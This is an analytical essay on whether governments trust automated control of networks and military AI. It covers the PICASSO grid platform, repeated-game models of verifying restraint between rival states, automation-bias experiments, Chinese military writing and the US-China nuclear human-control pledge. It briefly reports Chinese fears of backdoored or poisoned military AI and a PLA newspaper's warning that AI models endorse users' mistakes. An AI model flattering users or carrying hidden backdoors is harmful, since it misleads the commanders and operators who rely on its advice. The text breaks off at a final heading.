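# Government Trust in AI Decisions and Whether Rival States Could Share Control of Automated Networks

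## Automated control of networks and the problem of agreeing with a rival

Automated networked control is the use of software to monitor and steer a connected system, such as a fleet of satellites, without a human approving each action. Power grids, the internet, air traffic and parts of military command increasingly depend on it, and some of these networks cross the borders of states that distrust each other. This raises the questions of whether governments will leave such decisions to machines, and whether rival governments could agree on rules for the machines, check each other's, or run some of them jointly.

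The European electricity grid offers a working example, though among friendly states. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, or the frequency of the current drifts away from 50 hertz. Transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage lines, hold reserves to correct the drift, and since June 2022 a shared platform, PICASSO, has selected which reserves to use. ENTSO-E, the operators' European association, explains the cycle in *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions*. Each operator's controller calculates its area's energy shortage or surplus and sends the figure to PICASSO. The platform compares these demands with power suppliers' bids and picks the cheapest combination that the spare capacity on the lines between countries allows. It does this every four seconds, and the calculation takes less than one second. Nobody approves the individual decisions, which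 would be impossible at about 7.8 million runs a year (ENTSO-E, 2025). By November 2023, 26 operators from 23 countries had joined the project, though some had yet to connect (ENTSO-E, 2023).

A sister platform, MARI, handles slower reserves. Its software also chooses among bids automatically, but only after staff at a national operator have decided that they need the energy. In a purely advisory system, people decide after the software has done its calculation. For example, a program might read sensor data from a generator and predict a failure within 30 days, and an engineer then decides whether to replace the part. A bad prediction does no harm until somebody acts on it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a range of arrangements, from advice that a human can accept, reject or modify to full control by AI, with a fallback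 to manual operation when something fails.

The definition of automated networked control does not require machine learning. PICASSO, for example, is an optimisation program. The speed of automated decisions and the lack of approval for them are enough to create the political problem. Machine learning makes the problem worse because its decisions are harder to explain afterwards and its accuracy can decline as conditions change.

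### Trust in the machine and trust in the rival

A government that gives up this kind of control needs to trust that the system will do what its operators want, including in conditions its designers never tested. If a rival runs the system or has a share in it, the government also needs to trust the rival not to use its control over the system, or what it learns from the system, as a weapon.

A government can easily have one of these two kinds of trust without the other. It may be certain that a neighbour's grid controller works perfectly and fear it for that reason, because the controller would carry out a hostile order just as reliably. It may also trust an ally fully and still refuse to let the ally's untested software operate its circuit breakers.

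*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the risks of both automated control and reliance on foreign suppliers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical plant such as dams, pipelines and power stations. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also warn that a foreign supplier, which could be in a rival state, may have to follow its government's orders against its customer's interests. They therefore tell owners to ask whether a product can work without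 a constant connection to its vendor, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features.

Testing, safety thresholds and manual fallback address the risk that a machine might fail. The risk that a vendor's government will interfere needs different remedies, because no test carried out today can show what that government will order next year. The guidance is voluntary, so it shows what security agencies recommend but little about what governments do when automation is cheaper or faster. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) takes a similar position on critical infrastructure, accepting more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time, and where they keep the decisions with the gravest consequences. Finding out how much officials and soldiers actually trust such systems requires experiments.

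### Four levels of cooperation

Rivals can cooperate over automated networks without trusting each other much, and the forms of cooperation differ greatly in what they demand.

The weakest form of cooperation is for rivals to warn each other. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that helps each side avoid misreading the other. Neither side gives up any capability. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in 2026 is one example. Such measures are a modest form of arms control under the standard definition, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, takes this definition from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin.

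States can set common rules through cyber norms, which are stated expectations of how states should behave in computer networks. These norms are usually voluntary and not legally binding. For example, states might be expected to leave each other's power grids alone in peacetime. Existing cyber norms include the United Nations norms for cyberspace and the bilateral cyber deals between the major powers. Engineers can also build a common rule into equipment, as they have with the systems that keep aircraft from colliding. When a state breaks a cyber norm, the victim has to deal with attribution, which means working out and stating who carried out the operation. These are separate steps, and a government that knows the culprit may keep quiet to protect its sources.

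With shared oversight, each state still runs its own system but lets others see or check part of what it does. This lets them verify whether a state is keeping an agreement. Unlike attribution, which looks for whoever caused a harmful event, verification starts with a known party and a promise. Detecting a breach is not enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated collecting information from judging whether the cheating mattered, and both of these from having a countermeasure ready in time. Proposals to inspect a rival's AI data centres aim for shared oversight.

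Shared control is an arrangement in which no single state can operate or change a system alone. States can share a network without sharing control of it, because one party may hold a chokepoint, a part of the network from which it can watch the others or cut them off. The power grid that the Baltic states shared with Russia until 2025 carried this risk, and so does the key that secures the internet's address system. PICASSO comes fairly close to shared control. A German operator, TransnetBW, runs the calculation for the others, and each operator can reduce the cross-border capacity it offers if its own grid is at risk. But PICASSO's members also share electricity law and regulators who can settle disputes, and rivals usually have neither.

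### When restraint pays

Agreements between adversaries are uncommon. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Both sides would often gain from restraint, but each would gain more by secretly cheating while the other holds back. A simple repeated game shows when restraint can last despite this temptation.

Two states might, for example, promise to stay out of each other's grid controllers. In every round, each state either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each receives 3 points. If both break it, each receives 1. If only one breaks it, that state receives 5 and the other receives less than 1. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and each receives 1.

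Repetition changes the calculation, because a cheater now has a future to lose. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, and let q be the probability that the other side detects a breach in the round when it happens. Both states hold back until someone detects cheating; after that, both cheat for good. With d at 0.9, a state that cheats gains 2 at once. If the other side catches it, it loses 2 in every later round, and that whole stream of losses weighs as much as a loss of 18 today. Cheating stops paying when 18 times q reaches 2, so q has to be about 0.11. Writing T for the payoff from cheating alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual cheating, the general condition is:

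q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) proves a version of this condition and shows that it is exact. If the condition fails and a state can always secure at least the payoff from mutual cheating, no other arrangement based on what both sides can publicly observe will sustain permanent restraint.

The required chance of detection, q, is only 11 per cent, but this result depends heavily on patience. With d at 0.6, the future losses weigh only 3 and q has to be about 0.67. With d below 0.5, even perfect detection is not enough. A government that expects war next year, or expects the agreement to collapse for other reasons, can have a low d even if its leader is not short-sighted, because it has little future cooperation to protect. Slow reporting has a similar effect. If evidence arrives only every second round, the effective d drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and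 the required q roughly doubles, to 0.23.

Gan gets a comparable result from a different game, in which two countries pause the development of advanced AI and the follower has 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheats unseen. In the worked example, a 32 per cent chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter cheating, though the payoffs are illustrative and not estimated from data. At that threshold cheating is a poor bet on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time, which leaves the victim with little protection. On Gan's numbers, the most monitoring that either country would pay for at the start catches a cheat only about 49 per cent of the time. If breaking an agreement once could black out a country, a government may reasonably want a chance of detection far above the deterrence threshold and find that it cannot get it.

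Meeting the condition does not guarantee restraint either. Mutual cheating remains a stable outcome in both games, because a state that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating too.

The choice of how much detection is adequate is ultimately political. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, though neither figure came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

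### What inspection gives away

If a modest q is enough, distrust alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that with enough monitoring, each side will detect the other's cheating at once and respond, so neither needs to trust the other or care about its intentions. In the paper's model, a deal is then always available, however tempting the forbidden weapon. The paper attributes the rarity of deals to the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

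Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unattractive, but it must not expose so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. No deal works if preventing secret arming requires more monitoring than that limit allows. The main results also hold when they extend the model to two states that can both arm.

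Coe and Vaynman's historical cases follow this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how small its stocks were. In Iraq, the Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors looking for weapons would also have learned about his security while Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors to protect the regime. This reading assumes that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States. Other scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved the absence of weapons. If so, the trade-off between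 inspection and security was only part of the problem.

The repeated game can include this trade-off as a reduction in payoffs. Suppose inspection exposes secrets worth 0.5 a round to each side, so that mutual restraint is worth 2.5 instead of 3. If a cheater shields its own secrets and still receives the full 5, it gains 2.5 by cheating and loses only 1.5 a round if caught, so the required q rises to about 0.19. The table gives other values and includes the milder case in which inspection also reduces the cheater's payoff.

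| Cost of exposed secrets, per round | Required q at d = 0.9 | Required q at d = 0.9 if a cheater also bears the cost | Required q at d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | impossible |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | impossible |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | impossible |
| 2.0 | no agreement | no agreement | no agreement |

If inspection costs 2, restraint is worth exactly as much as mutual cheating, so an agreement offers no gain. The last column matters more in practice. An impatient government that could barely keep an agreement with free inspection cannot keep one when inspection costs 0.5.

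In the table, detection and exposure are separate quantities, but more detection usually brings more exposure. Suppose every extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.2 a round to the loss from exposed secrets. At d = 0.9, restraint then holds only if q lies between about 0.15 and 0.74. Below that range inspection is too weak to deter, and above it the lost secrets cancel the gains. If the loss is twice as large, no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman's argument also has a minimum and maximum level of inspection, though the mechanism here is cruder than theirs. They worry less about a steady loss than about the inspecting side deciding to use what it has learned.

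Software that controls networks looks like a hard case for this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar impact, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses limits what states can learn about each other. In Daley's summary, this problem is greatest where military and civilian versions look alike and sit inside the same industry. A program that balances a power grid meets both conditions, because the commands that keep the lights on can also turn them off, and the program runs inside a civilian system. Inspectors would want its network diagrams and control logic, which CISA lists among the data most valuable to an attacker.

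Several measures can soften the trade-off. A neutral third party can inspect a state and report only whether it is complying, if each side believes the other has not infiltrated that party. Satellites and other remote sensors can reduce the need to admit inspectors. Inspections can also be designed to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Daley warns that better analysis can help both to spot a violation in a thin stream of data and to extract secrets from it. Whether similar technical filters would work on AI data centres is unsettled.

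### What the model leaves out

In the repeated game, an alarm always means that somebody cheated, but real networks also fail, and failures can look like attacks. If an honest round still sets off an alarm 5 times in 100, an agreement with permanent punishment lasts 20 rounds on average even if nobody ever cheats. Expecting it to end early also makes cooperation less valuable, so the chance that real cheating triggers an alarm has to rise from 0.11 to about 0.21. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. One response is to wait for more evidence. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players punish only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the other side has kept to the agreement, and the test is set so that mistaken rejections are rare. A real cheater goes on profiting while the evidence accumulates, and a network that acts every four seconds can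 act many times during that wait.

Attribution problems weaken deterrence in a different way. In the two-player game, each player knows who broke the promise, but in a computer network a third state or a criminal group may have done it, or may have left traces that point to someone else. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of noticing a breach multiplied by the chance of attributing it to the right state with enough confidence to respond. A defender who notices 30 per cent of intrusions and can attribute 30 per cent of those has an effective q of 0.09, which is below even the most favourable threshold above.

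The model also leaves out private companies, although they own or run much of what an agreement would cover. For example, a grid company operates PICASSO. In Daley's account of a possible US–China agreement on AI training, laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of the work, each with its own secrets and incentives. A government can sincerely promise restraint and then find that a company on its territory has broken the promise or refuses to hand over the records that would prove it was kept.

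The game also leaves out breaches that nobody ordered, the omission most specific to automated systems. It assumes that a state cheats because it expects to gain, so the threat of punishment can deter it. But a controller may misread a sensor and cut power to a neighbour, or a defensive program may follow an intruder into another country's network, without any government having decided to cheat. The government responsible may even learn of the breach after the victim does. Harsher punishment cannot deter an accident, although it may push governments to test their systems more carefully. Such a breach is worse for the victim than an ordinary false alarm because the harm is real and the evidence points to the right country, misleading the victim only about intent. Permanent punishment would then destroy an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. A quick message that the system had malfunctioned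 could prevent this if the victim believed it, so an agreed channel for warnings, the weakest of the four levels, is more valuable than its position suggests. However, a state that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

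## Experiments on how far officials and soldiers trust AI advice

People can rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when the machine is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

Both errors have contributed to deaths in military service. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile that killed three people. The system's automated identification of aircraft failed, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that reading under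 extreme stress. A rule requiring humans to make the final decision would not have saved the airliner, because the crew already made that decision.

### One task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia they sampled only urban adults. The data are from 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use.

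Participants had to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, then identified ten more in the test rounds. In each test round they had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read in the instructions either that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In control rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

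The main measure was how often people changed their answer, which they did in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often. When the adviser was still being tested, people followed the algorithm more readily than the human.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to overestimate it, and people who know a lot to judge it about right. The results broadly fit this pattern. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

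The evidence for the top end of this curve is weaker than it appears. The 16 per cent figure matches the statistical model's prediction for a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. For a score of 0.86, the published coefficients imply about 19 per cent, close to the value at the start of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so few were experts.

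Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show too much trust in a machine, because the machine is sometimes right. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following a supposedly well-tested adviser. The results of participants who did badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. When AI advice led them to change an answer, the change corrected a mistake only about half the time among those with little background in AI, but nearly 70 per cent of the time among those with the most.

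The main analysis pools the nine countries and adjusts for differences between them, so it does not show whether Chinese or Russian participants trust AI more than Americans do. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, rather than White House officials, identify aircraft. This makes the sample more suitable for the task but the results harder to apply to heads of government.

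### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 future army officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, and 14 per cent answered both quiz questions correctly. They also did the task more accurately, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public.

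To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all these rounds, including those with correct advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

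The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Among the public, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

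The paper reports similar rates of algorithm aversion in the two groups, with the public rejecting correct advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. It concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on these results. The researchers say they kept only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of all rounds if advice is right or wrong at random. Yet their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the totals include rounds in which correct advice confirmed a correct first answer, participants who had no reason to change their answer were counted as averse, and the true rate is much lower.

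This problem weakens the finding on automation bias less. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were more accurate, so they probably gave more right first answers that wrong advice could change.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differ in nationality and recruitment, and the two surveys took place three years apart, during a period of rapid change in AI. Background in AI did not predict automation bias in the combined sample, which weakens the explanation that cadets do better because they know more about the technology. However, the test covered only a straight-line relationship, so it does not rule out a curved one.

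Whether the cadets were right to be so stubborn depends on how accurate the adviser was. It was right only half the time, but nobody told them that. The table shows what happens when a person whose first answers are right 80 per cent of the time works with machines of differing accuracy, assuming that person and machine make mistakes independently.

| Machine's accuracy | Machine is right when the two disagree | Final accuracy if the person never switches | Final accuracy if the person always follows the machine |
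|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 83% | 80% | 95% |

This person's reluctance to switch protects them from the worst machine but lowers their accuracy with the best one by 15 percentage points. A real system that was right only half the time would probably never be used on a warship or in a control room, so the experiment may make caution look wiser than it usually is.

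The experiment may also understate the danger of over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants had only ten rounds with a poor adviser, which gave them no time to become complacent. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. These may be the more likely mistake for someone monitoring an automated power grid.

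The setting was also far from a crisis. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants earned 0.1 per cent of the marks in a course for completing it. A minister deciding whether to believe a warning of attack would have conflicting advice, little sleep and no picture to check the warning against.

### Officers and targeting decisions

Some studies survey more experienced personnel, some of whom may later decide how militaries use AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train officers from whom the United States will choose its generals and admirals. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and cautions that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

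Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated how far they trusted it. The descriptions varied nine features at random, which let Lushenko estimate the effect of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It averaged 0.68 when humans shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, as trust was 0.31 lower at the highest casualty level than at two or fewer casualties.

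Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none. Lushenko emphasises this result, but officers trusted AI almost as much when the United States alone regulated it (0.66, against 0.67 under international regulation). They may simply have wanted someone to supervise the technology.

Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers were rating a technology in a war that had already begun and did not have to decide whether to start or widen it. Trust may also depend on age or rank. When Lushenko asked nearly 500 student cadets at US universities the same questions, they trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

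Ratings of trust may not predict what people do with a real system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to practice by using a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

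Preferring human sources is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable, so participants who hesitated to approve a deadly strike on a computer's recommendation may have been sensibly cautious. It is also unclear whether explanations help, because information that makes people more willing to follow a machine does not necessarily help them notice when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poor explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

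The Israeli results also contrast with early press reports that operators sometimes took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an individual operator's caution would have had limited influence, since an organisation's rules can make it rely too heavily on a machine even if its members are sceptical.

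The Australian Army Research Centre raises a different doubt, based on simulations that recorded what participants did when they faced ethical choices about lethal force. The findings suggest that people may sometimes ignore a decision-support system altogether, although researchers usually assume that people give its advice at least some weight. If people do ignore the advice, neither a better algorithm nor a warning about automation bias would change their decision.

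### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Evidence on Chinese attitudes comes mainly from what officers and engineers publish. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, or of its academies wrote 20 of the 59. Many of the others came from the defence industry and civilian universities.

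The authors shared many of the worries of their American counterparts. They feared that commanders would not trust recommendations that nobody could explain, that AI would fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. Some mentioned automation bias by name. Other problems were more specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Its exercises are a poor substitute, and some military records are still on paper.

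Security was another source of distrust. Chinese authors warned that an enemy could contaminate training data, tamper with algorithms or take control of a system, and that the PLA might not know whether someone had already penetrated its networks.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The writers of these articles still worried about hidden backdoors and new kinds of decision error, but they paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. By contrast, most of the scholars cited in Bresnick's earlier work thought that emerging technologies could undermine strategic stability. The PLA may have become less concerned, but the difference may also be due to who was writing. Wang and colleagues drew on journals linked to the PLA, while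 Bresnick's selection included civilian academics and articles specifically about strategic stability.

Published doubts about AI are an uncertain guide to Chinese policy. Bresnick notes that censorship may distort what appears and that authors may not know about the latest secret systems. The PLA has also continued to buy AI despite these doubts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's published procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that it was seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting.

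A military may buy AI it distrusts because it distrusts its own officers more. President Xi Jinping has purged many senior commanders, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that the PLA's turn to AI reflects a hope that machines will compensate for officers whose competence Xi doubts. Chinese military publications still insist that human commanders must make the final decisions, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. AI would do little to improve those decisions if it simply agreed with the commanders. In June 2026, the military's own newspaper described the risk that AI models might endorse their users' mistakes as a "severe threat", Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

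### What governments do

There is a similar gap in the United States between caution about AI and use of it. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that it delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, an army corps using Maven with 20 people working on targeting matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

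These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the system was right or how often officers rejected its suggestions. US policy still requires human judgement over the use of force, but the time available for that judgement depends on how quickly targets arrive. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate the AI system would find about 180 times as many targets, so the same staff would have less than one per cent as much time for each. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement can become a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

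Shereshevsky's main concern would apply even if AI were perfectly accurate. The laws of war permit attacks on many targets that armies have left alone, partly because they could not find and strike them all. AI lets armies find and strike more of these targets, so it could make a war more destructive even if every strike were lawful.

Governments have been more cautious about civilian infrastructure. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised keeping a human in the loop. The experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds. Industrial control systems usually run reliably for months at a time, and operators are most likely to stop checking a system when it is reliable. An operator who has never had to overrule the software may be slow to do so when it fails. Regular drills that include deliberately wrong advice would show how quickly operators overrule it and whether they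 also reject good advice.

The difference between war and infrastructure partly reflects who suffers from delay and error. A commander who waits may lose a target or be attacked first. The owner of a power station usually gains less from a faster decision, and a mistake can damage the owner's equipment and cut off customers. A government can therefore adopt AI quickly in one field and resist it in another without changing its mind about how reliable the technology is. It may even use a system it does not much trust if a rival seems likely to move first.

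### Why trust in one's own AI does not carry over to a rival's

In the aircraft, war-college and Israeli studies, the adviser or technology was on the participant's own side. None of the studies tested how people would respond to an adversary's machine advising them or controlling something they depend on.

A rival's system would lack much of what makes people trust their own. A military can test its own software, study its failures, train the staff who use it and decide when to switch it off, but for a rival's software it may have only the rival's assurances. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, but they had no particular reason to suspect a lie. A government negotiating over a shared grid would have reason to suspect one, because the other side would benefit from exaggerating how safe its controller was.

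Even genuine test results might not persuade people who start out suspicious. In the nine-country experiment, the description of an AI adviser's testing made a clear difference only to participants whose general trust in AI was above the median. Distrust of a hostile government differs from distrust of AI, but if it has a similar effect, evidence of good testing would mostly reassure people already inclined to cooperate.

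Israeli participants accepted the AI's information as readily as a human's once they had more detail. A rival could offer similar detail about its controller, such as which sensors it uses and what makes it cut a connection. But the same facts would help an enemy feed the controller false readings or trigger a shutdown. The transparency–security trade-off therefore affects the daily operation of a shared system as well as inspections.

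The officers in Lushenko's study trusted their own side's AI about equally whether an ally, China or Russia had also adopted it. Some said they felt less confident when an adversary had it, and one reasoned that China might have developed ways to counter a technology it also used. In China, PLA commentary on how the United States uses AI in war has increased, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026). Each side may learn more from using the technology about the other's weak points than about the other's good intentions.

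More encouragingly, the officers trusted their own AI more when international rules applied to it, so they may not see such rules as a threat to its usefulness. Shared control would probably meet more resistance than common rules, because the Chinese fear of hidden backdoors suggests that it would be hard to reassure a state about its partner's access.

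## Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear and other weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one rule for military AI, which concerns nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

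The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month for their governments' first talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) traces the Lima statement to those talks, after which the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

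### What the Lima statement leaves open

Before a leader orders a launch, satellites and radars detect a possible missile, software and officers assess what it is and where it is heading, and advisers present options, each with its targets. The leader then decides, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. The Lima wording covers the leader's decision but not warning, targeting or advice. The 2022 American, British and French commitment is wider because it requires human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision.

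The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in these other steps may give leaders false confidence in what they know. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm is right about 91 per cent of the time. The leader therefore has to judge how likely the rival was to attack before the alarm sounded, which no sensor can measure. A leader who hears only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks, and has ten minutes to respond, still formally makes the decision but may get it badly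 wrong.

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) reports that the five main nuclear powers already use some older AI techniques in their command systems, and that fear of falling behind could push them to add newer models before anyone has verified that those models are reliable. In 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said that the command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise these systems, TechSpot reported. AI built for conventional war could also influence a nuclear decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the Pentagon is using AI to sort data from all its services for commanders, and plans to connect nuclear command to the same effort.

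Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its promise. Nuclear inspectors have relied on physical measurements, and Fujimoto and Benz note that AI offers no equivalent that experts would generally accept. At a launch drill, an inspector would see an officer turn a key whether or not software could also send the launch order on its own, and engineers could change the software the next day. To learn more, the inspector would have to study how launch orders travel and what happens if the leader is dead. An enemy planning a first strike would want the same information, so the transparency–security trade-off is about as severe here as it can be.

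Russia has not made a matching pledge. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed extending the US–China consensus to Russia, Britain and France. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts a small crew in a bunker still has to act, but the system shows why a government that fears such an attack might want automation.

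The position of Donald Trump's administration is less clear. Biden was about to leave office when he met Xi, and their non-binding statement does not commit his successor. However, a defence law that Congress passed in December 2024 sets a similar policy for any administration: AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. Since then, Trump's administration has opposed or stayed out of several wider agreements on military AI, but it did not reject human control over launch in any of these cases.

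### A shared warning centre that never opened

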